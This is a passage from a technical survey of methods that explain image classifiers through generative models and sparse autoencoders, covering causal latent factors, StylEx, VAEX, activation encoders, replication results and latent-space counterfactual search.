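where D measures how well the generated data match the real data. With a VAE, D is the evidence lower bound from the ordinary objective. Without it, the decoder could produce anything that sways the classifier, including combinations of properties that never occur. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues mostly set λ to 0.05. That is less lopsided than it sounds, because C cannot exceed 0.69 nats with two classes, while D adds up the errors over all 784 pixels of a small image.

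Estimating C takes a lot of computation. At each step of training on images of threes and eights, the program draws 100 values of α and, for each one, 25 values of β. It decodes all 2,500 combinations, runs the classifier on the resulting images and averages the outputs for each α. The program then backpropagates the derivatives through the classifier to the decoder.

The analyst chooses K, L and λ step by step. With no causal factors at first, the analyst adds β factors until D stops improving, which sets the total number of factors. The analyst then converts one β factor into an α factor, raises λ until D is close to its earlier value, and repeats both steps until C stops rising. The final settings are the ones just before that plateau. The resulting K is an estimate of how many factors it takes to describe the decision.

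Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, found this procedure vague, since it doesn't specify what counts as a plateau or as close. For the classifier of threes and eights, they chose K = 1, L = 9 and λ = 0.001, compared with K = 1, L = 7 and λ = 0.05 in the original. They saw no significant difference in the results. Both versions arrived at a single causal factor, which is reassuring given that their values of λ differ fiftyfold.

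### Two classifiers simple enough to work out

A linear example shows what the influence term adds. Suppose the data are points in a plane whose two coordinates are independent and standard normal. The classifier is P(Y = 1 | x) = Φ(a·x), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The vector a has length 2 and points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest. The model has one factor of each kind, α and β, and its decoder is x = w_α α + w_β β with negligible noise, where w_α and w_β are perpendicular unit vectors.

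Every such pair of vectors reproduces the data perfectly, because a round cloud of points looks the same from all sides. A VAE trained on the data alone therefore has no reason to prefer one pair to another. The classifier settles the matter. Averaging over β gives

P(Y = 1 | α) = Φ( α (a·w_α) / √(1 + (a·w_β)²) ).

If w_α points the same way as a, then a·w_α = 2 and a·w_β = 0, and the probability is Φ(2α). Moving α from −1 to 1 raises it from 0.02 to 0.98. If w_α is at 45 degrees to a, both products equal √2 and the probability is Φ(0.82α), which rises only from 0.21 to 0.79 because part of the decision now depends on β, and averaging over β weakens the effect of α. At 90 degrees, the probability is 0.5 for every α. The corresponding values of C are 0.37, 0.15 and 0 nats. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that the aligned arrangement is best for every positive λ and in any number of dimensions,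 so in this case there is no trade-off between influence and realism.

They do compete with an "and" classifier, which returns 1 only if two conditions hold. Its probability is σ(a_1·x) · σ(a_2·x), where σ is an S-shaped curve and a_1 and a_2 are perpendicular. Suppose there are only two causal factors and σ is so steep that each condition either holds or fails. If the factors follow a_1 and a_2, the generated points fill all four quadrants of the plane, a quarter of them meet both conditions, and C is 0.56 nats. If both factors point along the diagonal between a_1 and a_2, every generated point lies on that diagonal, half of them meet both conditions, and C rises to its maximum of 0.69 nats.

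So the influence term alone favours a bad explanation, in which both factors do the same thing and a viewer would conclude that the classifier checks one condition when it checks two. Only D penalises this, because the generated points don't fill the plane as the real points do. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' analysis, the two directions lie close to the diagonal when λ is small and spread apart as λ grows. The choice of λ can therefore determine how many conditions the summary appears to contain.

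A related weakness appears when K is greater than 1. C scores the causal factors as a group and does not assign one condition to each factor, so rotating the factors among themselves and adjusting the decoder to match leaves C unchanged.

### Digits, clothes and a failed attempt with text

The first test with a VAE used a classifier that distinguishes handwritten threes from eights with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Changing the single causal factor opened and closed the loops that separate the two digits, and changed the classifier's output. Changing the seven other factors altered slant, thickness and other aspects of style, but not the output. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' comparison, saliency maps from four popular methods could not separate the loops from thickness or rotation, because all three affect the same pixels. With ones, fours and nines, the procedure gave two causal factors. Changing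 one gradually closed the open top of a four to form the loop of a nine, without moving the stem.

Interpreting pictures like these is subjective, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also ran a factor-removal test. The classifier sorted clothes from the Fashion-MNIST dataset into T-shirts, dresses and coats with 95.2 per cent accuracy, and the VAE had two causal factors (K = 2) and four others (L = 4). They encoded each validation image, replaced one factor with a random draw from the prior, decoded the result and measured the classifier's accuracy. For comparison, they also measured its accuracy on images encoded and decoded without any replacement. Replacing either causal factor reduced accuracy substantially, while replacing any of the others made a negligible difference. They report the accuracies only in a bar chart. Verhoeven and colleagues reproduced this result and found the same pattern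 with both sets of digits.

The test intervenes on inputs while keeping them fairly realistic, unlike blanking out pixels. But the test images come from the same decoder that was trained to concentrate influence in α. A good result therefore confirms that training succeeded on images this decoder can produce, but the classifier may still use another feature of real images that the decoder never reproduces.

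A guarantee that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues derive has the same limit. If C is close to its maximum, α alone predicts the classifier's decision with few errors. For the clothes, C was 1.03 nats out of a possible 1.10, which limits the error to under 5 per cent, and they infer that the causal factors explain at least 95 per cent of the classifier's behaviour. But this calculation covers only the classifier's decisions on generated images. If a pneumonia classifier uses both the cloudiness of the lungs and the hospital's marker, and the decoder leaves the marker out, only the cloudiness varies in the decoded images. α would then predict the output almost perfectly, and the guarantee would look excellent even though the classifier also relies on the marker.

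The VAE can also separate the factors when the images it generates are poor. With 8 filters in each layer of the VAE instead of 64, changing α still changed the classifier's output and changing β still did not, but the generated clothes only weakly resembled the training images.

The most practical objection is the training time. Verhoeven and colleagues found that adding the influence term made training take about five to six times as long. For threes and eights, the time rose from 5 minutes to 34, while the classifier itself had taken little more than a minute to train. They also tried the method on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The text VAE alone took more than five hours to train, and when they added the influence term, the model never separated causal factors from the rest. They doubt that the method, as it stands, will work beyond small datasets and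 simple classifiers.

### Penalising reconstructions that change the decision

A classifier-consistency loss is less ambitious, since it does not sort the factors and only discourages reconstructions that change the classifier's output. For a VAE, training would minimise

−L(x) + η · KL( f(g(z)) ‖ f(x) ),

where η sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a classifier gives a retinal photograph a 90 per cent probability of disease because of one small lesion, and the reconstruction, which lacks the lesion, gets 10 per cent. The missing lesion might cost almost nothing in pixel error, but the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats. The loss makes small details expensive to omit if the classifier depends on them.

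*Explaining in Style* is the fullest study of the idea. Its system, StylEx, is a generative adversarial network (GAN) with an encoder rather than a VAE, so it has no prior over codes and no KL penalty that would push its factors towards independence. The encoder turns an image into a code, and the system appends the classifier's output for that image. Further layers convert the result into a long list of "style" coordinates, from which the generator produces an image. These coordinates serve as latent factors because, in this type of generator, a single coordinate often controls a single visible attribute.

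StylEx trains on the sum of four losses. The adversarial loss rewards images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A regularising loss keeps the generator's response to its code smooth. The reconstruction loss compares the generated image with the original by their pixels, their perceived similarity, and the codes the encoder gives them. The fourth is the classifier-consistency loss.

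A search procedure called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that most affect the classifier's output. For the class "cat", it takes a set of images that the classifier does not label as cats. It changes each coordinate in both directions, generates the new images and records how much the classifier's score for "cat" rises. If a coordinate raises the average score in both directions, AttFind discards it as inconsistent. It selects the coordinate with the largest average effect, removes the images on which that change alone had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest, so later coordinates account for images that the earlier ones did not. The ranking is based on measured effects rather than correlation, because every score comes from running the classifier on a changed image. To explain a single image, one can list the coordinates with the largest individual effects or add changes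 one by one until the classifier's label changes.

The best evidence for including the classifier in training comes from an experiment that left it out. *Explaining in Style* reports how many of 1,000 random images changed class when AttFind could alter up to ten coordinates:

| Classifier | Classifier absent from training | Classifier included |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
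| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Training the generator with the classifier's outputs made almost no difference for faces, presumably because any good generator of faces produces the features these classifiers use. It was decisive for retinas, where the generator trained without the classifier had produced only images that the classifier labelled healthy. (Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten changes rarely suffice. With 40, the rate reached 94 per cent.) The comparison doesn't show how much the consistency loss contributed, because the generator trained without the classifier also lacked the classifier's output as an input.

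A user study tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute and then tried to pick the same attribute from two new animations, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They were right 96 per cent of the time for perceived gender, 98 per cent for perceived age, 93 per cent for cats and dogs and 92 per cent for leaves. For attributes from an earlier method, which picks coordinates by how much their values differ between classes, the figures were 78, 85, 65 and 91 per cent. When other participants described the attributes in a few words, all of them used "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier.

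These figures show that the attributes are easy to recognise and that changing them changes the classifier's decision, but they do not quite show that the attribute a person recognises caused the change. The consistency loss trains the generator through the classifier's derivatives, and faint patterns that mean nothing to a person can alter a classifier's output. A generator could learn to add such a pattern whenever it draws glasses. The adversarial loss discourages this, but neither the flip rates nor the user study would reveal it. Comparing the classifier's outputs on photographs of the same person with and without real glasses would be a better check.

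Replication has been difficult. *[Re] Explaining in Style* had to rebuild the training code from scratch and used smaller images. Its results, which included a user study with 54 participants, partly supported the original claims, but the poorer image quality rules out a direct comparison. It also found that images became less realistic as more attributes changed, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images that is lower for better ones. This matters for any explanation that needs several changes to change the predicted class. van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, a separate attempt under the same title, attributed the difficulty of replication to the long training time and gaps in the published details.

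Work on images has since moved to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses a text-to-image diffusion model to explain classifiers. It argues that StylEx finds only a limited range of attributes and may overlook others that affect the score. AttFind can indeed choose only among the coordinates that the generator has.

### Supplying the classifier's probabilities as an input

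StylEx gives its generator the classifier's output and also penalises inconsistent images. VAEX, the system in *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders for Visual Counterfactuals* (Vercheval and Pižurica, 2021), gives the classifier's probabilities for the image to both its encoder and its decoder, but has no such penalty. It is a hierarchical VAE, meaning that its code has several layers. The top layer holds the coarse content of the image and each later layer adds detail, which makes the images sharper than those of a simple VAE. Since one can compute the probabilities in advance, training never runs the classifier or needs its derivatives, which helps when the classifier is slow or closed to inspection.

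To make a counterfactual, one encodes a face, replaces the probabilities with those of the other class and decodes the result. On its own, this changed the decision of a classifier of men and women in only 13.9 per cent of cases, because the lower layers of the code specify the original's details so closely that they override the new probabilities. Vercheval and Pižurica introduced a parameter r that reduces the lower layers' influence. At r = 1, the value used in training, the code describes the original in full, and at r = 0 only the top layer comes from it. The success rate rose to 71.4 per cent at r = 0.8, 96.1 per cent at 0.6 and 100 per cent at 0. But less of the original face survives and the images are less realistic, with an FID of 66.0 at r = 0 against 48.1 for plain reconstructions.

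Some of the faces began to smile when the target class was "woman". Vercheval and Pižurica attribute this to a bias in the classifier, but their method can't establish that. The classifier is right 98.5 per cent of the time, so its probabilities nearly match the labels, and VAEX will add smiles if the women in the dataset smile more often than the men, whether or not smiles affect the classifier's output. The finished image changes the classifier's decision, but this shows only that all the changes together were enough. Testing the effect of smiles would require adding a smile alone and running the classifier again, as AttFind does with its attributes.

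### Switches in place of sliders

Each causal factor in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method is continuous, and can be hard to interpret when there are more than two classes. In *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a classifier of the letters A to F, with three causal factors out of ten. The most influential factor affected the bottom, middle and right strokes together. Lowering it turned one D into a B and another D into a C. This is to be expected, because the method's influence term scores the causal factors only as a group.

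Tran and colleagues want explanations of the form "this is an E because it has a bottom stroke and a middle stroke and no right stroke". They give each concept a switch s, which is 0 or 1, and a continuous value v for how the concept looks when present. The decoder receives the product s · v, so turning off the switch removes the concept whatever v is. The distribution of v allows only values of 0.5 or more, so a concept that is on can't fade into one that is off. Other factors describe the style of the whole letter. The influence term applies only to the switches, which encourages the model to represent features that don't affect the decision, such as the length of a stroke, outside the switches.

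A standard VAE's prior treats all factors as independent, but useful concepts tend to occur together, as the bottom and middle strokes do in every E. Tran and colleagues therefore also allow the switches to depend on each other. They estimate from the data how often each combination of switches occurs and use those frequencies to calculate the information flow. The information flow still equals mutual information, because that only requires the switches as a group to be independent of the remaining factors.

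Strong influence on the classifier was not enough to produce good concepts. On the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, one switch had a large effect on the classifier but explained nothing, because it replaced a four, seven or nine with a one. Tran and colleagues therefore added penalties to make the switches easier for a person to read. These favor switches that change few pixels and that either add ink or remove it, but not both. They then obtained a switch for the top stroke that separates seven from one. For the letters, they found switches for the bottom, middle and right strokes. Turning off the bottom stroke of an E gives an F, turning off the middle stroke gives a C, and turning on the right stroke gives a B.

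To check the switches, they flipped each one on test images and counted how often the classifier's decision changed. In some runs that assumed the switches were independent, the estimated information flow was high but few decisions changed. The estimate agreed better with the count when it used the observed frequencies. A large value of the influence term C during training therefore does not guarantee a large effect on actual inputs.

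The readability penalties may be misleading, however, because they come from the user rather than the classifier. If a classifier recognised letters by their overall proportions, a model limited to adding or removing a few pixels could not show this. It would instead produce whichever strokes most affected the classifier's output.

### What "causal" can mean here

Once a decoder and a classifier are joined, we can set one factor to a chosen value, hold the others fixed and compute the classifier's new output. This is an intervention in the full sense, and it can show that changing the factor changes the classifier's output on images from this decoder. The factor-removal test, AttFind, the switches flipped by Tran and colleagues, and the traversals run through the classifier in the last section all justify this kind of claim. A regression of outputs on factors does not justify it, and neither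 does VAEX's training.

People usually also want to say that a visible property, such as the shape of a bird, changes the output. That follows only if the latent factor controls that property and nothing else. The independence of the latent factors doesn't guarantee this, because it is assumed in the prior, not discovered in the data. In the Waterbirds photographs, most birds match their background, so a VAE might well store bird and background in one factor. If the classifier uses only the background, that factor has a strong causal influence on the output, training will favour it, and a viewer who names it "type of bird" will be wrong. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note that mutual information generally measures correlation and that its causal reading is valid only if their modelling decisions are. According to *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*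 (2025), which builds explanations from sets of pixels, tools for explaining black-box classifiers make the same assumption by default, treating their variables as causally independent.

The values tried for a factor also have to be ones that real inputs take. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) measures a factor's causal influence by sweeping it from −3 to 3 and recording how much the decoded output changes. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) notes that some factors vary much less than this. If a factor has an effective standard deviation of 0.1, a value of 3 is 30 standard deviations from the mean, and the change in the output mostly reflects how the decoder behaves on codes unlike those it was trained on. By the paper's calculation, the sweep then exaggerates the factor's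 influence about tenfold. Neither paper involves a classifier, but the same problem arises when a classifier labels the decoded images, because it will return a confident answer even for a meaningless image. The sweep should therefore be scaled to the spread of the factor's values across the whole dataset, not to the encoder's uncertainty about a single input, which tends to be smallest for the most informative factors.

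None of these methods supports the still stronger claim that the property causes the disease, or whatever else the label stands for. *Explaining in Style* states that its altered images need not correspond to any change in the true label, because the classifier may be biased. Researchers have since applied its system to retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays to suggest new links between visible features and illness. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review, notes that the approach is not designed to infer causality and that social and other biases in the data can complicate the results.

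One response is to drop the generative model. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that when a GAN or diffusion model supplies the counterfactual, it can be hard to tell whether the result reflects the classifier, the generator's model of realistic images or a side effect of the optimisation. The paper instead constructs changes directly from evidence that the classifier has been shown to use, so that an auditor can trace each change back to an earlier explanation. It also argues that, for an audit, an image close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class is more informative than a realistic one. Dropping the generator removes a source of error, but also the assurance that the altered image could have occurred in the data, which was the main reason for using a VAE.

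## Encoding the classifier's internal activations

Researchers can prevent the generator from distorting an explanation by dropping the generator or by using it only for display, not in the calculation. For the second option, they train the latent-variable model on the classifier's activations instead of its inputs.

Choose one hidden layer and write φ(x) for the list of numbers it computes from the input x. The later layers, f_top, turn this list into class probabilities:

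f(x) = f_top(φ(x)).

Two different inputs with the same φ(x) get the same probabilities. They also get the same latent code, because the encoder receives only φ(x), so the summary cannot include anything the layer has discarded. For example, if a speech detector discards the opening silence of a recording in an early layer, a factor learned from a later layer can track that silence only through other information that the later layer kept.

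Small features are also more likely to be included in the code. The VAE in the pneumonia example left out the hospital's marker, but a classifier that relies on the marker has to represent it in its layers, where it may account for much of the variation.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained classifier on a dataset and record φ(x) for every input.
2. Train an autoencoder on these lists, so that each one gets a code z and the decoder can turn z back into approximate activations.
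3. Train a separate image generator to draw the original input from the reconstructed activations.
4. Change z and decode it to altered activations. Feed these to f_top to get the new decision, and to the generator to get a picture.

The new decision doesn't depend on the picture, so a poor generator cannot corrupt it. But this also means the picture may not show what the decision is based on. For example, the code may contain the hospital's marker while the generator, trained on pixel errors, leaves it out of the picture.

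### Flipping bits in a face classifier

Gat and colleagues applied this procedure to classifiers of celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. Each classifier had six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and they encoded the output of the first fully connected layer, which is the last hidden layer. Each latent factor in their discrete VAE is a bit. To compute derivatives through the random bits, they trained with the Gumbel-softmax method, which replaces each bit with a random value between 0 and 1. They trained the image generator only after freezing the VAE, so that image generation could not influence the code.

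Gat and colleagues intervene by flipping the code and comparing the pictures before and after. For the label "attractive", the pictures generated from three people of different ages, skin colours and sexes all showed a young woman. After the flip, the figure looked older. They infer that the classifier associates attractiveness with young women and its absence with older men. For "big nose", the flip changed the skin colour. They leave it to the user to decide whether such associations are biases.

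Their measurements cover three labels:

| Label | Accuracy | Accuracy with reconstructed activations | Same decision after reconstruction | Decision changed by the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 92.1% | 91.8% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| Attractive | 79.1% | 78.7% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Big lips | 85.2% | 80.3% | 89.7% | 92.1% |

The VAE preserves almost everything the classifier needs for the first two labels, but not for "big lips". About 70 per cent of the photographs lack that label, so always answering "no" would be right that often. Reconstruction removes roughly a third of the classifier's advantage over this baseline. The last column shows that the code contains the class, but it doesn't show which concepts determine the class, because a code with one bit for the class and no other useful content would do just as well.

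Whether the pictures show the right concepts is a separate question. A generator might draw on parts of the layer that the classifier hardly uses. Gat and colleagues therefore measure how sensitive a function g is to the i-th number in the layer, a_i, with the functional Fisher information

I_i(g) = E[ (∂g/∂a_i)² / g ],

where E averages over random noise added to a_i. They compute this for the generator and for f_top, and add a penalty that shrinks as the two sets of sensitivities align. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for perfect alignment, rose from 0.43 to 0.84 for smiling and by similar amounts for the other two labels. That is mainly a sign that training worked, because the penalty rewards nearly the same quantity. In their illustration, flipping the code of an unsmiling face produced a toothy smile only when they had used the penalty.

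They also trained two classifiers on deliberately biased photographs. Most of the smiling people were women in the first training set and men in the second. The pictures for "smiling" looked feminine for the first classifier and masculine for the second. This difference may reflect what the classifiers learned, but it could also come from the generator's training data. Suppose the layer keeps only whether a person is smiling. The generator still has to draw a whole face, and the drawing with the smallest average error is roughly the average smiling face in its training data. If the generator learned from the same photographs as the first classifier, this face would look feminine even if the classifier had ignored gender. Gat and colleagues themselves note that the generator must compensate for information the layer has lost.

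Their best evidence comes from a test that did not use the generator. They edited real photographs with StyleCLIP, a tool that changes images according to a text prompt, and ran the classifiers on the results. Changing the apparent age moved one person's score for "attractive" from 0.28 to 0.51 and another's from 0.60 to 0.40. Changing the apparent gender moved one score for "smiling" from 0.05 to 0.58 and another from 0.82 to 0.03. These are single examples, and the prompt "female face" may also add a smile, as VAEX sometimes did when its target class was "woman".

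### Separating what a layer represents from what it ignores

Comparing several images generated from the same activations can show which details the generator guessed, which a single image can't. If a layer encodes whether a face is smiling but not its gender, the generated faces should all smile but differ in gender. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) presents a method for drawing such samples.

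They first train an image autoencoder as a VAE, with extra losses that keep its pictures sharp. Its code e describes the whole image, including whatever the classifier ignores. They then train an invertible network t, whose calculation can run exactly in either direction. Given the classifier's activations a = φ(x), it turns e into a list of numbers v of the same length:

v = t(e | a), and in reverse e = t⁻¹(v | a).

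Training minimises, up to a constant,

½‖v‖² − log |det ∂t/∂e|.

The first term pulls v towards zero. The second prevents t from shrinking everything to a point. Together they make v follow a standard normal distribution whatever the value of a. So v contains no information about a, and it has to hold everything in the image code that a does not determine.

For example, suppose a, v and e are single numbers, with a and v standard normal and e = 0.8a + 0.6v. The network would learn v = (e − 0.8a)/0.6. The layer would then account for 0.8² = 64 per cent of the variance of e and discard the remaining 36 per cent.

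To inspect a layer, Rombach and colleagues hold a fixed, draw several values of v, run t backwards and decode the results. The layer represents the features that stay the same across the pictures and discards those that vary. They tried this on FaceNet, a network that recognises people by mapping each face to a list of numbers, its embedding. The pose of the head varied more and more in deeper layers, as it should in a network that identifies people from any angle, but glasses stayed in place at every layer.

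A second invertible network translates the image code into named factors such as hair colour, age and glasses. It learns each factor from pairs of images that share the property, so the names come from labels rather than from someone inspecting a traversal. One factor can then be exchanged between two faces to measure how far FaceNet's embedding moves. It moved furthest for gender and glasses, which suggests that FaceNet may fail to recognise people who have put on glasses. This test is stronger evidence than the samples because it changes the input and measures the response. But changing the gender factor also changed hair length, so part of FaceNet's apparent sensitivity to gender may be sensitivity to hair. Rombach and colleagues regard such coherent changes as a strength because they match the data, but the changes are a drawback for explaining FaceNet.

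The named factors also show how a layer changes during training. Rombach and colleagues trained a classifier on digits with random colours, which are useless for the task. After 4,000 training steps, a late layer accounted for 38.4 per cent of the variance in the factor for background colour and 2.6 per cent in the factor for the digit. After 36,000 steps, the figures were 2.8 and 36.1 per cent. The network had learned to discard most of the colour information by this layer, rather than keep it and ignore it later.

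### Sparse autoencoders

Since about 2023, most work on activations has used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in place of VAEs. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, explain the motive. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. An SAE tries to give each feature its own latent factor. Its encoder computes a long list s of factors, most of them zero for any given input, and its decoder adds up one fixed direction d_j in activation space for each active factor:

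a ≈ s_1 d_1 + … + s_m d_m + constant.

A standard SAE minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_j |s_j|,

where â is the reconstruction. A VAE's penalty limits the information in the code, whereas this one limits the total size of the active factors. Another version, Top-K, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest factors for each input.

The most visible difference is that an SAE, unlike a VAE, usually has more factors than its input has numbers. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) used 16,384 factors to describe a layer of 2,048 numbers in a classifier of breast X-rays. The largest SAEs have tens of millions of factors, though many may be useless. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites one with 34 million factors, of which 64.7 per cent never became active.

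Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, explain why a VAE cannot easily use different factors for different inputs. When a VAE does not need a factor for some input, it fills the factor with random noise, which the decoder has to learn to ignore. The simplest way is to give the factor a weight of zero, but this shuts it off for every other input too. A VAE therefore tends to use the same factors for all inputs. An SAE can use a different selection for each input because its unused factors are exactly zero and add no noise. On language model activations, Lu and colleagues' VAE needed 88 active factors on average, while an SAE needed 38 and had a slightly smaller reconstruction error. On images of digits, the two needed about the same number. A two-class classifier's activations probably vary less than a language model's, so a VAE's fixed set of factors may be adequate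 there.

An SAE's decoder produces activations, not images, so researchers usually find out what a factor represents by looking at the real images that activate it most. These images contain no details invented by a generator, but they show only the factor's extreme values. They may also share several properties, so it can be unclear which one the factor represents. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) doesn't need these images. It gives a vision-language model an empty image, switches on one factor in the vision encoder and prompts the model to describe the image. Other work still generates images from activations, including *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), which presents V-LENS, a method for translating a model's hidden states into images.

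A low reconstruction error is not evidence that the factors mean anything. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found that SAEs explained about the same share of the variance in a trained language model's activations as in an untrained copy's. Chiaburu and colleagues found that several measures of how interpretable a vision SAE's factors are did not correlate with one another.

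### Variational sparse autoencoders

Lu and colleagues combine the two designs in VAEase, a VAE that multiplies each factor by 1 − σ_j(x) before decoding. A factor that the encoder leaves as pure noise has σ_j close to 1, so it is scaled to nearly 0, as in an SAE, while a factor that the encoder fixes precisely has σ_j close to 0 and passes through almost unchanged. On the language-model activations, VAEase used only 22.5 active factors on average and had the smallest error of the models tested.

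A more direct combination has failed. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, added a VAE's random noise and KL penalty to a Top-K SAE. Public versions of this model fix the standard deviation at 1 and never sample. This reduces the KL divergence of each factor to ½μ², so the model is a Top-K SAE with a penalty on large values. When Baker and Li turned sampling on, the share of variance that the model explained fell from 90 per cent to 33 per cent or less. Removing the KL penalty recovered only 3.9 per cent of the loss, so the noise was the main cause. The factors just above and just below the cutoff typically differ by about 0.0001, while the smallest noise the model allows has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The noise therefore largely determines which factors are selected. In one model, two passes over the same word selected sets of factors that overlapped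 barely more than random sets.

Baker and Li tested one small language model, so the result may not hold elsewhere. They suggest putting the randomness into the choice of factors, or using a prior that gives each factor some probability of being exactly zero. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a prior of this kind to reconstruct signals from indirect measurements. None of these three works is about explaining a classifier.

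### A sparse autoencoder on a deepfake detector

Sahoo and Junkin (2025), in *The Deepfake Detective*, used SAEs to study a detector of faked faces. They built the detector from the vision encoder of Qwen2-VL-2B and trained SAEs on the activations of five layers for 250 real and 250 fake images. Unlike most SAEs, these compress their input, with one factor for every eight activation values in the layer, up to 16,384 factors.

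Sahoo and Junkin report that only 5 to 15 per cent of the factors were active for a typical image, although their appendix gives an average of 20.8 per cent. They conclude that the detector's representation is sparse and redundant, but the small dataset makes this a weak inference. With 500 images and 16,384 factors, an SAE could reproduce every image's activations by using one factor per image, leaving over 15,000 factors unused whatever the network had learned. The SAEs did more than memorise the images, since the error on held-out activations was below 5 per cent, but unused factors are still to be expected.

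To find out what the factors respond to, Sahoo and Junkin added four kinds of flaw (warped geometry, inconsistent lighting, blurred face edges and mismatched colours) to images at eight levels of severity. More than 80 per cent of the factors had a correlation below 0.2 with severity, and only a few hundred exceeded 0.5. One factor in a middle layer became active mainly for warped faces.

These are correlations, so the researchers also ran a steering test. They added a multiple α of a chosen direction to the factors and measured the detector's accuracy. Accuracy rose with α to a peak near 1.5 and fell when α was negative. The direction therefore affects the decision, but the test doesn't isolate single factors, such as the one for warping, or compare the direction with random ones of the same size. It is also unclear how much accuracy could have improved, because the detector was already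 almost perfect on its training images.

Correlation and intervention also pointed to different layers. Individual neurons correlated most strongly with warping and blur in the fourth of the five layers, but changing the activations affected the output most in the earliest blocks, with scores of about 50, compared with less than 14 in the last block. Sahoo and Junkin conclude that the early layers encode most of the evidence of forgery. However, changing an early block affects everything after it, so a large effect there does not prove that the block specialises in detecting fakes.

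### Present in the layer but not used

A layer excludes what earlier layers have discarded, but it may still hold things that later layers ignore. Suppose the last hidden layer contains two numbers, one for smiling and one for glasses, and the classifier multiplies them by 3 and 0. An autoencoder has to reproduce both, so it gives glasses a factor, even though changing this factor would never affect the decision. In general, if an SAE's factor j increases by δ, the activations move by δ·d_j and the classifier's score changes by approximately

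δ · (d_j · ∇f_top),

where ∇f_top is the derivative of the score with respect to the activations. The factor has no effect, to this approximation, if the two vectors are perpendicular.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that relying on correlations here can be misleading. It ranks SAE factors in language models by their statistical association with the answer. When a model completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey, removing the top-ranked factor barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked factor raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Among removals that had some effect, derivatives correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a regression. Derivatives of f_top are just as easy to compute for a classifier.

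Nakka's results for breast X-rays contain both kinds of evidence. In several cases, the classifier nearly regained its original performance when Nakka kept only about ten of the most active factors for each class and set the rest to zero. This resembles the factor-removal test in the last section, but it needs no image decoder. Nakka also found a factor that marks a patch of background and is active whether or not the X-ray shows suspicious calcifications. Nakka takes this as evidence that the classifier partly relies on the background. But activity alone doesn't show that the later layers use the factor, and a factor that is equally active in both classes does little to tell them apart. Removing only this factor would show whether the classifier relies on it.

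The image generator can also add detail that the layer's activations don't contain. Rombach and colleagues generated pictures of animals from several layers of the image classifier AlexNet. Pictures made from a convolutional layer had an FID of 23.6, and those made from only the final class probabilities were almost as realistic, at 27.4. The probabilities for "wolf" specify hardly anything about the animal's pose or surroundings, so the invertible network and the decoder supplied them. Drawing many samples makes such additions visible, because they differ from picture to picture. One can also run the classifier on a generated picture and check that the chosen layer produces the same activations the picture was made from. But a match doesn't confirm every detail, because images that differ only in details the layer doesn't encode produce the same activations.

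## Searching the latent space for inputs that change the decision

Most of the methods so far describe how a classifier behaves across many inputs, whereas counterfactuals explain a single decision, such as a rejected loan application. StylEx can build counterfactuals by changing one coordinate at a time. A more general search changes all the latent factors at once, using the classifier's derivatives to choose the direction of change.

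Given an input x and a target class y′, this search looks for the code z′ that minimises the objective introduced earlier:

ℓ( f(g(z)), y′ ) + λ · d( x, g(z) ).

The classification loss ℓ is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to y′ for the decoded input. The distance d might be the sum of the absolute pixel differences. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss by ln 9, or about 2.2, so such a change lowers the overall objective only if it adds less than 2.2/λ to the distance. A large λ keeps the counterfactual close to x, but may prevent the search from reaching the other class.

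### Why the search needs a decoder

Minimising the same expression over the pixels directly tends to produce the faint, meaningless patterns described earlier, because tiny changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a classifier has a linear score, with 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 on each pixel. Shifting every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score adds 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9. That can raise a probability from 12 to 87 per cent, while a person sees only faint noise. The shifted image is also very close to x, so it gives the expression a low value.

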